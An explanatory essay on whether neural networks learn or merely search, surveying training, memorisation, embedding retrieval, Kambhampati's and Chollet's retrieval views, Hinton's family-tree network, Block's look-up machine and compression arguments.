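# Do neural networks learn, or only search? The claim that all AI is advanced search

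## What "learning", "search" and "retrieval" mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) consists of such networks, including the language models that power chatbots by predicting the next piece of a text. Engineers set the parameters through a procedure called training, and they say that the network learns from it. Some critics reject that word. They say that a trained network looks up or blends patterns supplied by its data and its designers, so AI is an advanced form of search. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an online essay that disputes this view, lists its usual versions: language models are "just" shallow pattern matchers, "just" massive look-up tables or "just" autocomplete engines. The essay accepts that these comparisons are partly true, but objects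 that they suggest, without showing, that the models only memorise and cannot handle unfamiliar data. Other people regard learning as a kind of search, and so see no conflict between the two.

The dispute is partly about words. "Search" has at least four meanings in the field, and scholars have defined "learning" in dozens of ways.

### How training works

The *Introduction* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning compares parameters to knobs that change what a program does when turned. A program with its knobs at fixed settings is a model, and all the models the knobs can produce make up a family. People choose the family when they design the network, and training picks one member of it.

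A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, adds another parameter and then, typically, replaces any negative result with zero. Without that last step, many layers would be equivalent to a single layer and could fit only straight lines and flat planes to the data.

In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the computer scientist Stratos Idreos gives the example of a network that looks for tumours in medical images. Its developers collect hundreds of images that show tumours and hundreds that do not, each with the right answer attached. The parameters start at random values, so the first answers are worthless. The developers' software then repeats a loop, which Deep Learning with Python's *Mathematical building blocks* sets out in five steps:

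1. Draw a small batch of examples at random.
2. Run the network on them to get its predictions.
3. Compute the loss, a single number for how far the predictions lie from the right answers.
4. Work out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.
5. Move every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

The fourth step is the hard one. A naive method would change one parameter at a time and look at the result. Suppose a parameter stands at 0.3 and the loss at 0.5. Raising the parameter to 0.35 gives a loss of 0.6, and lowering it to 0.25 gives 0.4, so it should go down. With billions of parameters this would take far too long. But every operation in the network is smooth enough for calculus to apply, and calculus yields all the slopes in one pass. The list of slopes is the gradient, and the update rule is

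new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient.

This is gradient descent. Training is slow and may get stuck in a shallow dip if the steps are too small, and it ends up in more or less random places if they are too large. Nobody writes down what a tumour looks like, although people chose the images and supplied the answers.

### Memorisation, generalisation and interpolation

A falling training loss shows only that the network fits the examples it was trained on. *Fundamentals of ML*, a later chapter of the same textbook, Deep Learning with Python, demonstrates this with MNIST, a standard collection whose training set holds 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The chapter shuffles the labels, so that a picture of a 7 may be labelled 2 and no rule connects pictures to labels. The training loss still falls, even for a fairly small network, but performance on other images does not improve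 at all. A network that fits random labels has memorised its examples, storing each one "much like a Python dictionary", a look-up table built into the Python programming language.

Developers therefore hold some cases back. They train the network on one set, compare designs on a second (the validation set) and keep a third (the test set) for a single final check. The validation set cannot serve as the final check, because each time developers adjust the design to suit the validation results, a little information about those cases leaks into the model. Giving right answers on cases outside the training data is called generalisation. Training typically improves generalisation up to a point, after which the network starts to fit accidental patterns in its training examples and gets worse on everything else, which is called overfitting.

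Memorisation need not be word-for-word storage. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models, describes a "mosaic" form, in which a model patches a passage together from several partly overlapping training texts. So a sentence that appears nowhere in the training data does not by itself prove that the model has generalised.

Interpolation means answering by blending known cases around the new one. Deep Learning with Python makes it the main explanation of why networks generalise. An MNIST image is a grid of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 possible shades each, so there are 256 to the power of 784 possible images, but hardly any of them look like digits. Those that do form a connected region, in which one digit can change into another through intermediate shapes that all still look like digits. A network that has approximated this region can place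 a new digit among its neighbours. This blending is subtler than averaging pixels, which usually doesn't produce a digit. Interpolation only helps with cases close to known ones, so extrapolation, which means answering for cases beyond them, needs something more.

### Embeddings and embedding-based search

Retrieval means answering by finding stored material and returning it. The simplest kind needs an exact match, as when a phone looks up a number by name. Embeddings allow retrieval by similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, an image or some other item, and similar items get similar lists. A trained network produces the lists, as Lattice's *ML Foundations (for engineers)* notes. Cosine similarity is a common measure of how alike two lists are. It is 1 when the lists, drawn as arrows, point the same way, and 0 when the arrows are at right angles.

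Suppose a library holds two documents, one on mending a punctured bicycle tyre and one on baking flatbread. A network turns each document into a list of numbers called an embedding. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. The tyre document becomes (0.8, 0.2) and the bread document becomes (0.1, 0.9), and the library stores both lists. When a reader types "how to fix a flat", the same network turns the query into (0.9, 0.1). The program compares this list with each stored one, finds a similarity of 0.99 to the tyre document and 0.22 to the bread document, and returns the tyre document. An exact-match search for "flat" would have returned the bread document.

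Embedding-based search always returns the nearest stored item, even if that item is irrelevant or false. Its comparisons are only as good as the embeddings, which training produced. Anyone who says that AI is "just" embedding-based search still has to explain how the network came to put punctures near flat tyres.

A language model appears to do something different. It turns the text so far into numbers, passes them through its layers and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. No step returns a stored document, unless engineers attach a separate retrieval system and add what it finds to the prompt. Deciding whether the computation still amounts to a disguised blend of stored text requires evidence.

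### Four things called "search"

To most people, search means looking something up in an index. A web search engine keeps a list that connects words to pages, and it ranks the matches. According to the London Review of Books (2025), Google first improved on its rivals by ranking a page by the pages that link to it, and those pages in turn by the links they receive. An article in Communications of the ACM contrasts such engines with language models. An index is a database, so an engineer can change one entry in it, as one updates a phone number. According to the article, language models "are not databases" but hold relationships between bits of text, which they use to predict further bits. Embedding-based search belongs with the index because it also looks through a store of separate items.

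Training is also a search, through settings of the parameters. François Chollet, in a textbook passage included in Arundel Notes' *What is Deep Learning?*, calls machine learning "an automatic search process" that looks for useful ways to transform data, guided by feedback, within a space of possibilities fixed beforehand. The software designer Stephen Wolfram gives a very simple example of such a search in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* He replaced the network with a grid of cells, each following one of a few simple rules, and replaced gradient descent with trial and error. At each step he changed one cell's rule at random and kept the change if the total error on the training examples did not rise. After 50,000 such changes, the search had turned the grid into a program that came close to computing the function he wanted.

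Run-time search happens later, while a finished system is answering. The system tries many moves, plans or proofs and keeps the best. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example. One network proposes promising moves, another component evaluates the resulting positions, and the program cuts off poor branches before the possibilities become too many to explore. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, says that "there's no search in a pure LLM", meaning a large language model that simply writes one piece of text after another. Some systems add search by having the model write many candidate answers and a second network pick the best.

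Reading a look-up table is the most limited of the four. The program finds the row for the input and returns the answer in that row. It has nothing to compare or try out, and it returns no answer for an input without a row.

Whether "AI is advanced search" is true depends on what "search" means. The slogan is true of training, but this does not contradict the claim that networks learn, because Chollet defines learning as that search. If "search" means search at run time, the slogan fits AlphaGo but not a language model that generates text without exploring alternatives. If it means querying an index, the slogan describes tools that engineers attach to networks, not the networks themselves. The strongest version of the critics' point is that the parameters store the training cases in some compressed form, and that the network answers by looking them up, allowing for near matches and blends.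 Experiments can provide evidence for or against this claim.

### Definitions of learning

Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite a count of more than 50 definitions of learning across psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. Computer scientists most often quote the one in Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997). By that definition, a program learns if more experience E improves its performance on a class of tasks T, as measured by P. For a checkers program, E could be practice games and P the share of games it wins.

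By this standard, trained networks clearly learn. Riddle (1999), in lecture notes on the definition, points out that it also covers rote learning, and even a database that answers more queries after its users update the entries. A critic could fairly object that a definition a database can meet settles nothing. Riddle also stresses that much depends on P. If P counts answers to questions already on file, storage is enough, but if it counts only unseen cases, the system must generalise. *Models of Learning Systems* (1978) instead places systems on a spectrum according to what changes inside them: databases alter assertions, adaptive controllers alter parameters, and systems that form concepts alter structures. Gradient descent alters parameters, and it is an open question whether this produces anything like a new structure.

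The psychologist Jan De Houwer has argued since 2013 for a functional definition of learning, one that refers only to behaviour and its causes. In the version he wrote with Sean Hughes, which Lövdén and colleagues discuss, learning is a change in how a system responds to a stimulus, caused by regularities in the system's environment. A newborn's grip reflex fades with age, which counts as learning if repeated touches to the palm caused it, but not if the brain would have lost the reflex anyway. *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports De Houwer's view that most people think of learning as a mechanism for storing information, which makes systems hard to compare because they probably store it in different ways. By the functional definition, a network has learned if it classifies a scan differently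 because of regularities in earlier scans, whatever went on inside it.

Lövdén and colleagues object that a system can learn something and never show it. Their definition therefore also requires an internal change. The system must process information from its environment, and its properties must change in a way that alters what it could do and how it reacts to that information. They intend the definition to cover machines.

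None of these definitions mentions understanding. Mitchell's applies however the improvement comes about, and De Houwer's deliberately leaves out what happens inside the system. Everyday usage is more demanding, since dictionaries define learning as acquiring knowledge, skill or understanding. Some computer science definitions also require more than better performance. One, quoted in Maclin's lecture slides *Machine Learning*, describes learning as "constructing or modifying representations of what is being experienced". Critics who say that networks do not learn often mean that they do not understand, and better test scores do not by definition answer that objection.

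### An example with temperatures

For example, a table might store the Celsius equivalents of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 °F. A user might then ask for 57 °F and 500 °F, neither of which is in the table.

| Method | 57 °F | 500 °F |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest stored pair | 15.6 °C | 37.8 °C |
| Blend of the stored pairs on either side | 13.9 °C | none: no pair lies above 100 °F |
| Fitted straight line | 13.9 °C | 260 °C |
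| True value | 13.9 °C | 260 °C |

The nearest stored pair to 57 °F is the one for 60 °F, so retrieval is off by 1.7 degrees. For 500 °F it returns the value for 100 °F, which is far off. Storing more pairs can make the first kind of error as small as one likes for temperatures up to 100 °F, and by Mitchell's definition the table would then be learning. But more pairs would not fix the second error until someone stored one near 500 °F. Interpolation gets 57 °F exactly right because the true relation is a straight line, but it gives no answer for 500 °F, which is outside the stored range.

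The fitted line has two parameters, a slope of about 0.556 and an intercept of about −17.8. Gradient descent can find both from random starting values. The line still converts any temperature after the eleven pairs are deleted, and none of those pairs contains the slope. For people who say that networks learn, the essential point is that training turned a list of cases into a rule that also applies to cases outside the list.

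The critic answers that a person chose to fit a line, and that the data did not require it. Infinitely many curves pass through all eleven points, and some of them give 0 °C for 500 °F while agreeing with the line at 57 °F to ten decimal places. In practice, no test between 0 and 100 °F would expose them. Somebody's decision before training began ruled them out, and all learning requires some such preference. Deep Learning with Python takes this side in general terms, stating that a model contains only "what you put into it", which is its architecture and its data.

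But the person who chose a line did not supply the slope. With other data, the same choice would have produced a line that converts inches to centimetres. Choosing a large network narrows the possible results far less than choosing a line does. The network that classified MNIST digits belonged to a family flexible enough to fit shuffled labels as well as true ones, so the choice of family cannot by itself explain why, with true labels, the network also classified digits that were not in its training data. The textbook's explanation is that handwriting has a regular structure, which training picks up while fitting the examples.

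## The view that trained models retrieve and interpolate

Subbarao Kambhampati and François Chollet, two computer scientists who have worked out the sceptical view in detail, argue that a language model produces text by fetching patterns stored during training and blending them. Both accept that the result can be text that nobody wrote, and serious sceptics rarely claim that a model is a literal look-up table.

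### Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval"

Kambhampati studies automated planning, or how a program can find a series of actions that reaches a goal, at Arizona State University. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it, in the simplest case by counting which words followed them in a body of text. Counting works only for short sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples, so most longer sequences never occur in any text, and a table of counts has no entry for them. According to Kambhampati, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, used about 3,000 preceding pieces of text to predict the next one, so it had to estimate probabilities for sequences that were not in its training data.

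Kambhampati calls what such a model does "universal approximate retrieval". The model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word instead of returning a stored record, and it predicts each word from the text so far, including the words it has already produced. This procedure cannot guarantee an exact copy of anything. If a model has a 99% chance of producing the original word at each step, it will reproduce a 100-word passage without error about 37% of the time, and a 500-word passage less than 1% of the time. Kambhampati attributes both the "creativity" that people admire in these models and the false statements known as hallucinations to this process.

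Kambhampati worries that when a model solves a reasoning problem, the answer may come from memory. Interviewers used to ask job candidates why manhole covers are round. The first candidates had to work it out, but later ones had read the answer, so the question no longer showed whether they could think. The same doubt applies to any model trained on much of the web. His group therefore renamed the objects and actions in some planning problems without changing the logic. GPT-4's performance collapsed, while conventional planning programs were unaffected.

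He also discounts the usual ways of getting better results. Further training on solved problems might raise a model's score, but he thinks it only turns planning into retrieval from a larger store of solutions. If a person keeps prompting until the plan is right, he gives the credit to the person. He compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unintended cues. In two studies from his laboratory, having models check their own work made results worse, because they rejected good solutions and accepted bad ones.

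The argument about further training would also apply to people, who plan better after practising on solved problems. We don't conclude from this alone that they have only memorised the solutions. If every gain from training counts as retrieval, no test score could count against the theory. The renamed problems are better evidence, because retrieval and planning should give different results on them.

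Kambhampati still sees a use for language models. He recommends having a model propose plans and a separate program check them. If a plan fails, the program sends the errors back to the model, which proposes another. Because the program can prove whether a plan works, any plan it accepts is guaranteed to be correct.

### Extending the view to reasoning models

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, write a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, explain how developers train a model like R1. The developers start with an ordinary language model and a collection of questions whose answers a program can check. In each round of training, the model writes several attempts at each question, the program picks out those that end in the right answer, and training adjusts the parameters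 to make such attempts more likely.

Kambhampati and his co-authors describe this as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". At first the model guesses and the checking program tests the guesses. After many rounds, the model produces on its first try answers it once reached only with the checker's help. Some early attempts have to succeed, because otherwise the checker has nothing to select. The process also has to continue as problems grow, because a model trained to multiply numbers of a certain length quickly gets worse on longer ones.

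Some researchers doubt that the text a model writes before its answer is a record of reasoning. To test this, they examined models trained to imitate the step-by-step record of a search algorithm. Many of the steps these models wrote were invalid, such as removing an item from a list that did not contain it, yet the models still gave right answers after some of the faulty records. The test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the invalid steps. This is good evidence that plausible steps need not explain a right answer, but it doesn't show that the answer came from retrieval.

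Kambhampati and colleagues concede that o1 and R1 are a clear improvement and were the first models to make real progress on the renamed planning problems. They write that "the jury is still out" on whether such models have moved beyond approximate retrieval.

Their account also stretches the meaning of "retrieval". In Kambhampati's earlier version, a model rebuilds text that people wrote, but in this one, it rebuilds solutions that an earlier state of the model generated and that passed a program's check. A person need not have written these solutions. Someone who believes that networks learn could describe the same process as practice.

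### Chollet's database of programs

In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, Chollet starts with word2vec, a 2013 Google system that represented each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gave a result close to the list for "queen". The same step turned other male nouns into female ones, although nobody had trained the system to do this. Chollet treats this step as a tiny program that takes in one word and returns another. Because language models are vastly larger, he thinks they hold millions of programs, some complex enough to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare.

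He therefore compares a language model to a database in which the entries are mostly programs, and a prompt to a query. In "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the instruction to rewrite in a style is the key that selects a program, while "Shakespeare" and the poem are the program's inputs. Unlike the entries in an ordinary database, these programs vary continuously. "Lyrically rephrase this text" would select a neighbouring program with similar but not identical results. A query can also land between entries, so users can get out far more than went in, though not all of it will be true or even meaningful. Chollet calls this only a mental model and advises readers to keep several such models.

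His textbook Deep Learning with Python states the view more harshly. It describes a network as a curve fitted to data, which can only store information and no longer changes after training. In one of its examples, from ChatGPT's first months, the model was asked whether 10 kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers is heavier, and it answered that they weigh the same. That is the right answer to a well-known trick question about one kilo of each, and the model had repeated it regardless of the numbers.

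In the same chapter, Chollet grants that training does more than store examples. In his view, intelligence requires extracting reusable abstractions from experience and recombining them on the spot to deal with something new. He writes that gradient descent does "a decent job" of the extraction, although it needs far more data than a person does. But he denies that an ordinary language model can do the recombining.

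### How Chollet's position has moved

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to defeat memorisation, and 88% with far more computing power. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, had scored 5%. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet still described ordinary models as "memorize, fetch, apply", but wrote that o3 had overcome their basic limitation because it could recombine its knowledge while answering. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked. Chollet guessed that it searched through many possible chains of written steps, with a second model judging which were promising. He noted that OpenAI had trained this version on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and that nobody had measured how much this helped.

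His later papers limit this concession. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) credits reasoning systems with some "fluid intelligence", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It says they can reliably automate a type of task if the training data covers the subject well and a program can check the answers. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), on which Chollet also worked, still describes models without the reasoning step as limited to "memorization and interpolative retrieval". It argues that reasoning models also remain tied to their training, but now depend on having practised the right kind of reasoning rather than on having seen the task itself. Both papers say that human reasoning, by contrast, does not depend on knowledge of a subject. This is debatable, since people also tend to reason badly about subjects they barely know.

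Chollet still says that ordinary models answer by querying a store. He now thinks that reasoning models also search at run time, which is a different sense of "search", and he regards this as a real advance.

### Whether a language model is even a search engine

*Deep Learning: The Ultimate Search Engine*, an online essay, calls language models "like Google on steroids" but does not mean it as a criticism. It treats their success as evidence that memory makes up more of intelligence than people thought. According to the essay, people underestimate how often somebody has already answered their question. Programmers, for example, think their problems are new when others have published close equivalents. The essay's explanation is that early humans lived in bands of about 100, whose elders could remember most of what mattered, so people have little feeling for a store of knowledge as large as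 the web. The essay adds that solving a somewhat new problem takes two searches. To prove a theorem, one must find useful earlier theorems and then try out ways of combining them. The essay describes deep learning as excellent at the finding and much weaker at the combining.

In *This is not the page you're looking for* (2026), a guest post on Linda McIver's blog, Nick Falkner thinks "search engine" is too generous a term for generative AI. He objects that it makes up an answer when there is none to find, whereas a proper search can establish that something is not there. Someone looking for a sock in a messy drawer has to examine every sock before giving up, but in a sorted list of a million items, about 20 comparisons are enough to tell whether a given item is present. Computer scientists build systems that rely on this certainty.

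Training also loses sources and exact wording. A web search result has an address where the reader can check it, but a language model without an attached retrieval system blends many texts and keeps no record of which ones shaped a sentence. It generates any references it gives in the same way as the rest of its text.

These objections count against the slogan as well as the technology. If a language model cannot indicate that an item is missing or identify where its answer came from, "advanced search" describes it poorly. The critics can still claim that everything in its answers derives from what it stored.

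### Compression, meaning and social use

The best-known analogy for that claim comes from "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", a February 2023 *New Yorker* essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail, and software fills the gaps with plausible approximations when it displays the picture. Chiang describes a photocopier that stored similar-looking parts of a page only once. When a German company copied a floor plan on it, three rooms of different sizes all came out labelled 14.13 square metres. The copy was sharp, so the error was easy to miss. Chiang regards ChatGPT's hallucinations as errors of this kind. He also suggests that ChatGPT impresses people because it paraphrases, and that they would take it for a search engine if it quoted web pages word for word.

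Chiang saw that comparing models to compression could also support the view that they learn. The most efficient way to compress a file containing a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and discard the sums. He took GPT-3's failure to add large numbers as evidence that it had not worked out those rules. Models have since become much better at arithmetic, so his example is out of date, but one of his opponents' main arguments is now that good compression may require finding the rules.

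In a 2020 paper, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what the words mean, because nothing in the text connects them to the world. In a 2021 paper, Bender, Timnit Gebru and others called language models "stochastic parrots". In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender objects to the term "AI" because it groups together programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, match faces or generate text. She writes that this grouping creates "the illusion of something that can learn flexibly", when the programs are separate systems built for separate purposes.

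Bender accepts that trained systems generalise by extracting patterns from training data and applying them to new inputs, and that one type of algorithm can serve many tasks. She rejects the claim that researchers are close to a general learner as flexible as a person. Her point about separate systems is convincing for protein prediction and Go but weaker for language models, since a single model can translate, write code and answer questions with the same parameters. Her point also counts against the claim that all AI is search, which treats a mixed collection of systems as one thing.

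Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies" (*Science*, 2025) that large models, like writing, print, libraries and their catalogues, give people access to what other people have worked out. They compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what many people know into a form that others can use. They argue against thinking of large models mainly as intelligent agents. On their view, the important questions are who benefits and how institutions should adapt.

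Any one of these positions could be right even if the others are wrong. Kambhampati denies that ordinary language models reason, but he trusts planning programs that are reliable without understanding anything in Bender's sense. Farrell and his co-authors could be right to describe models as a cultural technology whether or not models reason or understand, since the term covers both a library and a textbook whose writer discovered something new.

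### The argument in steps

The claim that a trained network adds nothing of its own needs a longer argument than any of these writers gives. The steps of that argument follow, each with the dispute it raises.

| Step | Point of dispute |
|---|---|
| 1. The training objective rewards reproducing patterns in the data. | Whether the best way to reproduce the patterns is to find the rules behind them |
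| 2. The design fixes in advance what the parameters can express, and training only selects from this. | Whether selecting from fixed possibilities is a kind of learning |
| 3. So the features that a network uses come from its data and its designers. | Whether training creates features, a question on which people cite Pedro Domingos's theorem relating networks to kernel machines, which compare new inputs with stored examples |
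| 4. The parameters hold the training cases in compressed form. | How much a model stores, and whether anyone can trace its answers to particular texts |
| 5. To answer, the network fetches stored patterns and blends them. | Whether networks also carry out procedures, such as the steps of an addition |
| 6. Blending works only near the training data. | How models perform on problems unlike any in that data |
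| 7. The parameters stay fixed after training, so a finished model acquires nothing new. | Whether picking up a task from the prompt counts as learning |
| 8. So the model contributes nothing of its own. | Whether discoveries made with AI come from the model or from the people and programs around it |

The weakest step in the argument is inferring what the network contains from its training objective. The objective defines success but leaves open how the network achieves it. A pupil marked only on reproducing the answers in a book might memorise them or work out the method, and a teacher could not tell which from the marks alone.

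Kambhampati and Chollet would not accept every step of this argument. Kambhampati values language models as sources of ideas, and Chollet says that training produces abstractions. People who repeat the popular slogan use their arguments to reach a stronger conclusion than either of them does.

### What the view predicts

If models retrieve and blend, their success should depend on how familiar a problem is rather than how hard it is. Deep Learning with Python states that a model will fail at a simple problem if it is sufficiently new and succeed at a difficult one that its training data covers well. The cleanest way to test this is to change a problem's surface details while keeping its logic, as Kambhampati's group did.

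The view also predicts that models will be sensitive to wording, because a prompt works like an address and a small change leads to a different place. The textbook cites a riddle that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, since Alice counts too. Models tended to get it right with numbers common in online versions and wrong with others. Such errors are strong evidence that the models lacked a firm grasp of the rule, but weaker evidence for retrieval, because a system that had learned the rule imperfectly might make them too.

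If the parameters store compressed cases, it should also be possible to trace an answer to the training texts it came from, and a model trained without those texts should answer differently. It is less clear what evidence would confirm this idea. An answer that depends on three near-identical passages looks like retrieval. An answer influenced slightly by each of thousands of texts could be a blend of them, but it could also come from a general rule learned from many examples.

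Some of the sceptics' specific forecasts now look wrong. The textbook reports that o3 scored only in the low double digits on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles released in March 2025, and that ordinary models scored about zero. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think leads the public ranking with 84.6%. Chollet and colleagues respond that the newer models had probably trained on a great deal of similar material, though they say they cannot measure how much this helped. The reply is reasonable, but if sceptics inferred from every success that the training data must have covered the problem, their theory would be impossible to refute. To test the prediction, researchers need a way to measure how familiar a problem is to a model that does not depend on whether the model solved it.

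## The view that training produces knowledge nobody supplied

The opposing case starts with a network that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, built in the mid-1980s and still cites against the sceptics. It was so small that he knew every fact in its training data, so there is no doubt about which problems were new to it. R&D World quotes him calling the idea that language models store text and "pastiche" it together "nonsense". In the abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he describes today's models as descendants of the small network, which stored no sentences but could complete ones it had never seen.

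### Hinton's family-tree network

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) uses two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relations, such as father, wife, aunt and nephew, connect the people. A fact consists of a person, a relation and everyone who has that relation to the person. For example, Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer. Hinton trained a neural network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees and held back the other four.

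The network has one input unit for each of the 24 people and one for each relation. To ask for Colin's aunts, Hinton switched on the units for "Colin" and "aunt" and left the rest off. In this code any two people are equally different, so Colin is no more like his sister Charlotte than like any of the Italians. The 24 person units feed into six units in the next layer, so the network has to describe each person with six numbers. Further layers combine this description with a similar one of the relation, and 24 output units, one per person, give the answer.

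After 1,500 passes through the 100 facts, the network answered all of them correctly. This did not surprise Hinton, since a lookup table could do the same, and he was more interested in the six person units. One distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate value for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of these properties was in the inputs. Hinton writes that the network found generation by "searching for features that make it easy to express the regularities", so he too used the word "search" for what he regarded as learning.

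None of the six units encoded a person's sex. According to Hinton, this is because each relation already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman), so the sex of the person in the question adds nothing. But one of the units that encoded the relation also encoded the sex of the answer. Training had produced the features that helped with this task, and these were not simply the ones a person would have listed.

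Such features help because one unit can contribute to many facts. Suppose a unit becomes active whenever the person in the question is old and the relation connects people of the same age, as "husband" does in these conventional families. That unit can make the network favour old people as answers. Hinton calls this a micro-inference, and it also works for questions that were not in the training data.

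Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights. It answered all four held-back questions correctly the first time and three the second. Matching inputs directly to outputs would have failed because the raw correlations favored wrong answers. During training, the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the right one.

The network was tested on only eight answers, and networks of this kind had trouble when researchers held back many more facts. Paccanaro and Hinton's *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding* describes a later method that generalised better on family relationships. Hinton also created favourable conditions by giving the trees the same shape, making the network represent each person with six units, and shrinking every weight slightly after each update to discourage unnecessary ones. But he did not choose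 the features. He says that they were "only implicit" in the facts, and he concedes that there was no theory of how examples should determine what a learner concludes. "Knowledge nobody supplied" therefore means knowledge that the facts supported but nobody had written down or built in.

In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), the writer Robert Wright points out that large language models begin training with nothing like a dictionary and that nobody gives them one, yet they end up with a detailed system for representing what words mean.

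### Counting the possible prompts

A table of word counts has no entry for most long sequences, and a look-up table of whole prompts would fail for the same reason. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of twenty words. A large training set holds about 10¹³ tokens, so it contains at most about 10¹³ of these strings, or one in every 10⁶⁷.

The comparison overstates the case, because most of the 10⁸⁰ strings are gibberish. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller of about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. On that figure, a training set could contain as many as 1% of all sensible twenty-word sentences. But there are 10³⁰ possible pairs of such sentences, so the argument becomes overwhelming for prompts of a paragraph or more.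 It is weaker for short questions, because people do not choose their words at random and many ask the same things.

The sceptic can accept all this and reply that new strings are made of old parts. The same 10,000 words form only 10¹² three-word sequences, fewer than the tokens in the training set, so the data could include nearly every one that people use. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval".

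Still, anything that answers a new prompt by using old cases needs a way to tell which cases are similar, and in what respect. In Hinton's network, the input code made all the people equally similar, and training produced the useful similarities. A sceptic who says that models blend similar cases has to explain where the similarities come from.

### Block's conversation machine

Block used an imaginary look-up table to argue that sensible conversation does not prove intelligence. Programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies make sense. The list is finite because the words and the time are limited. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the person's next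 remark, it keeps only the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

This machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, holds instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence.

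One objection to Block's lookup machine is that it could not exist. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, and with 10¹⁵ possibilities for each, the table would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be conceivable, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That answers the objection, but it limits how far sceptics can apply his argument to real machines. No real machine can hold such a table, so if one replies sensibly across a wide range of new conversations, that is evidence, though not proof, that it is doing more than looking up replies.

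Block also says his argument does not apply to every machine people design. If engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to its parents.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, propose treating the claim that a language model is only a look-up table as a null hypothesis, which researchers keep until evidence refutes it. Animal psychologists do much the same when they try to rule out reflexes before crediting an animal with thought. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models are more than tables, because they can blend patterns from their training data flexibly enough to produce something new. Kambhampati describes the models similarly but draws the opposite conclusion. Millière and Buckner point out that many empiricist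 philosophers have thought flexible copying of abstract patterns from experience could be the basis of intelligence, and these philosophers see blending as one way of learning.

### The argument from compression

Ted Chiang's remark that the best way to compress a million sums is to work out arithmetic can be made exact. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses a standard measure called description length. A rule compresses a set of data if

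length of the rule + length of whatever the rule leaves unexplained < length of the data.

A list of the sums of all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries of about 11 bits each, or about 11 million bits in total. A short program for addition can replace the entire list. If 1% of the entries contain misprints, the program also needs a list of 10,000 exceptions at about 31 bits each, or about 310,000 bits. The program and its exceptions are still about 35 times shorter than the original list.

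This applies to language models because a model that predicts text better can be used to compress it further. A standard coding method uses one bit for a token to which the model gave a probability of one half, and about ten bits for a token to which it gave one in a thousand. A model also has limited storage. The largest version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to figures that Millière and Buckner cite. That is about 29 tokens per parameter, and measurements of storage capacity confirm that this is too many to keep word for word. Storing a rule that covers many cases uses the limited space better than storing the cases themselves.

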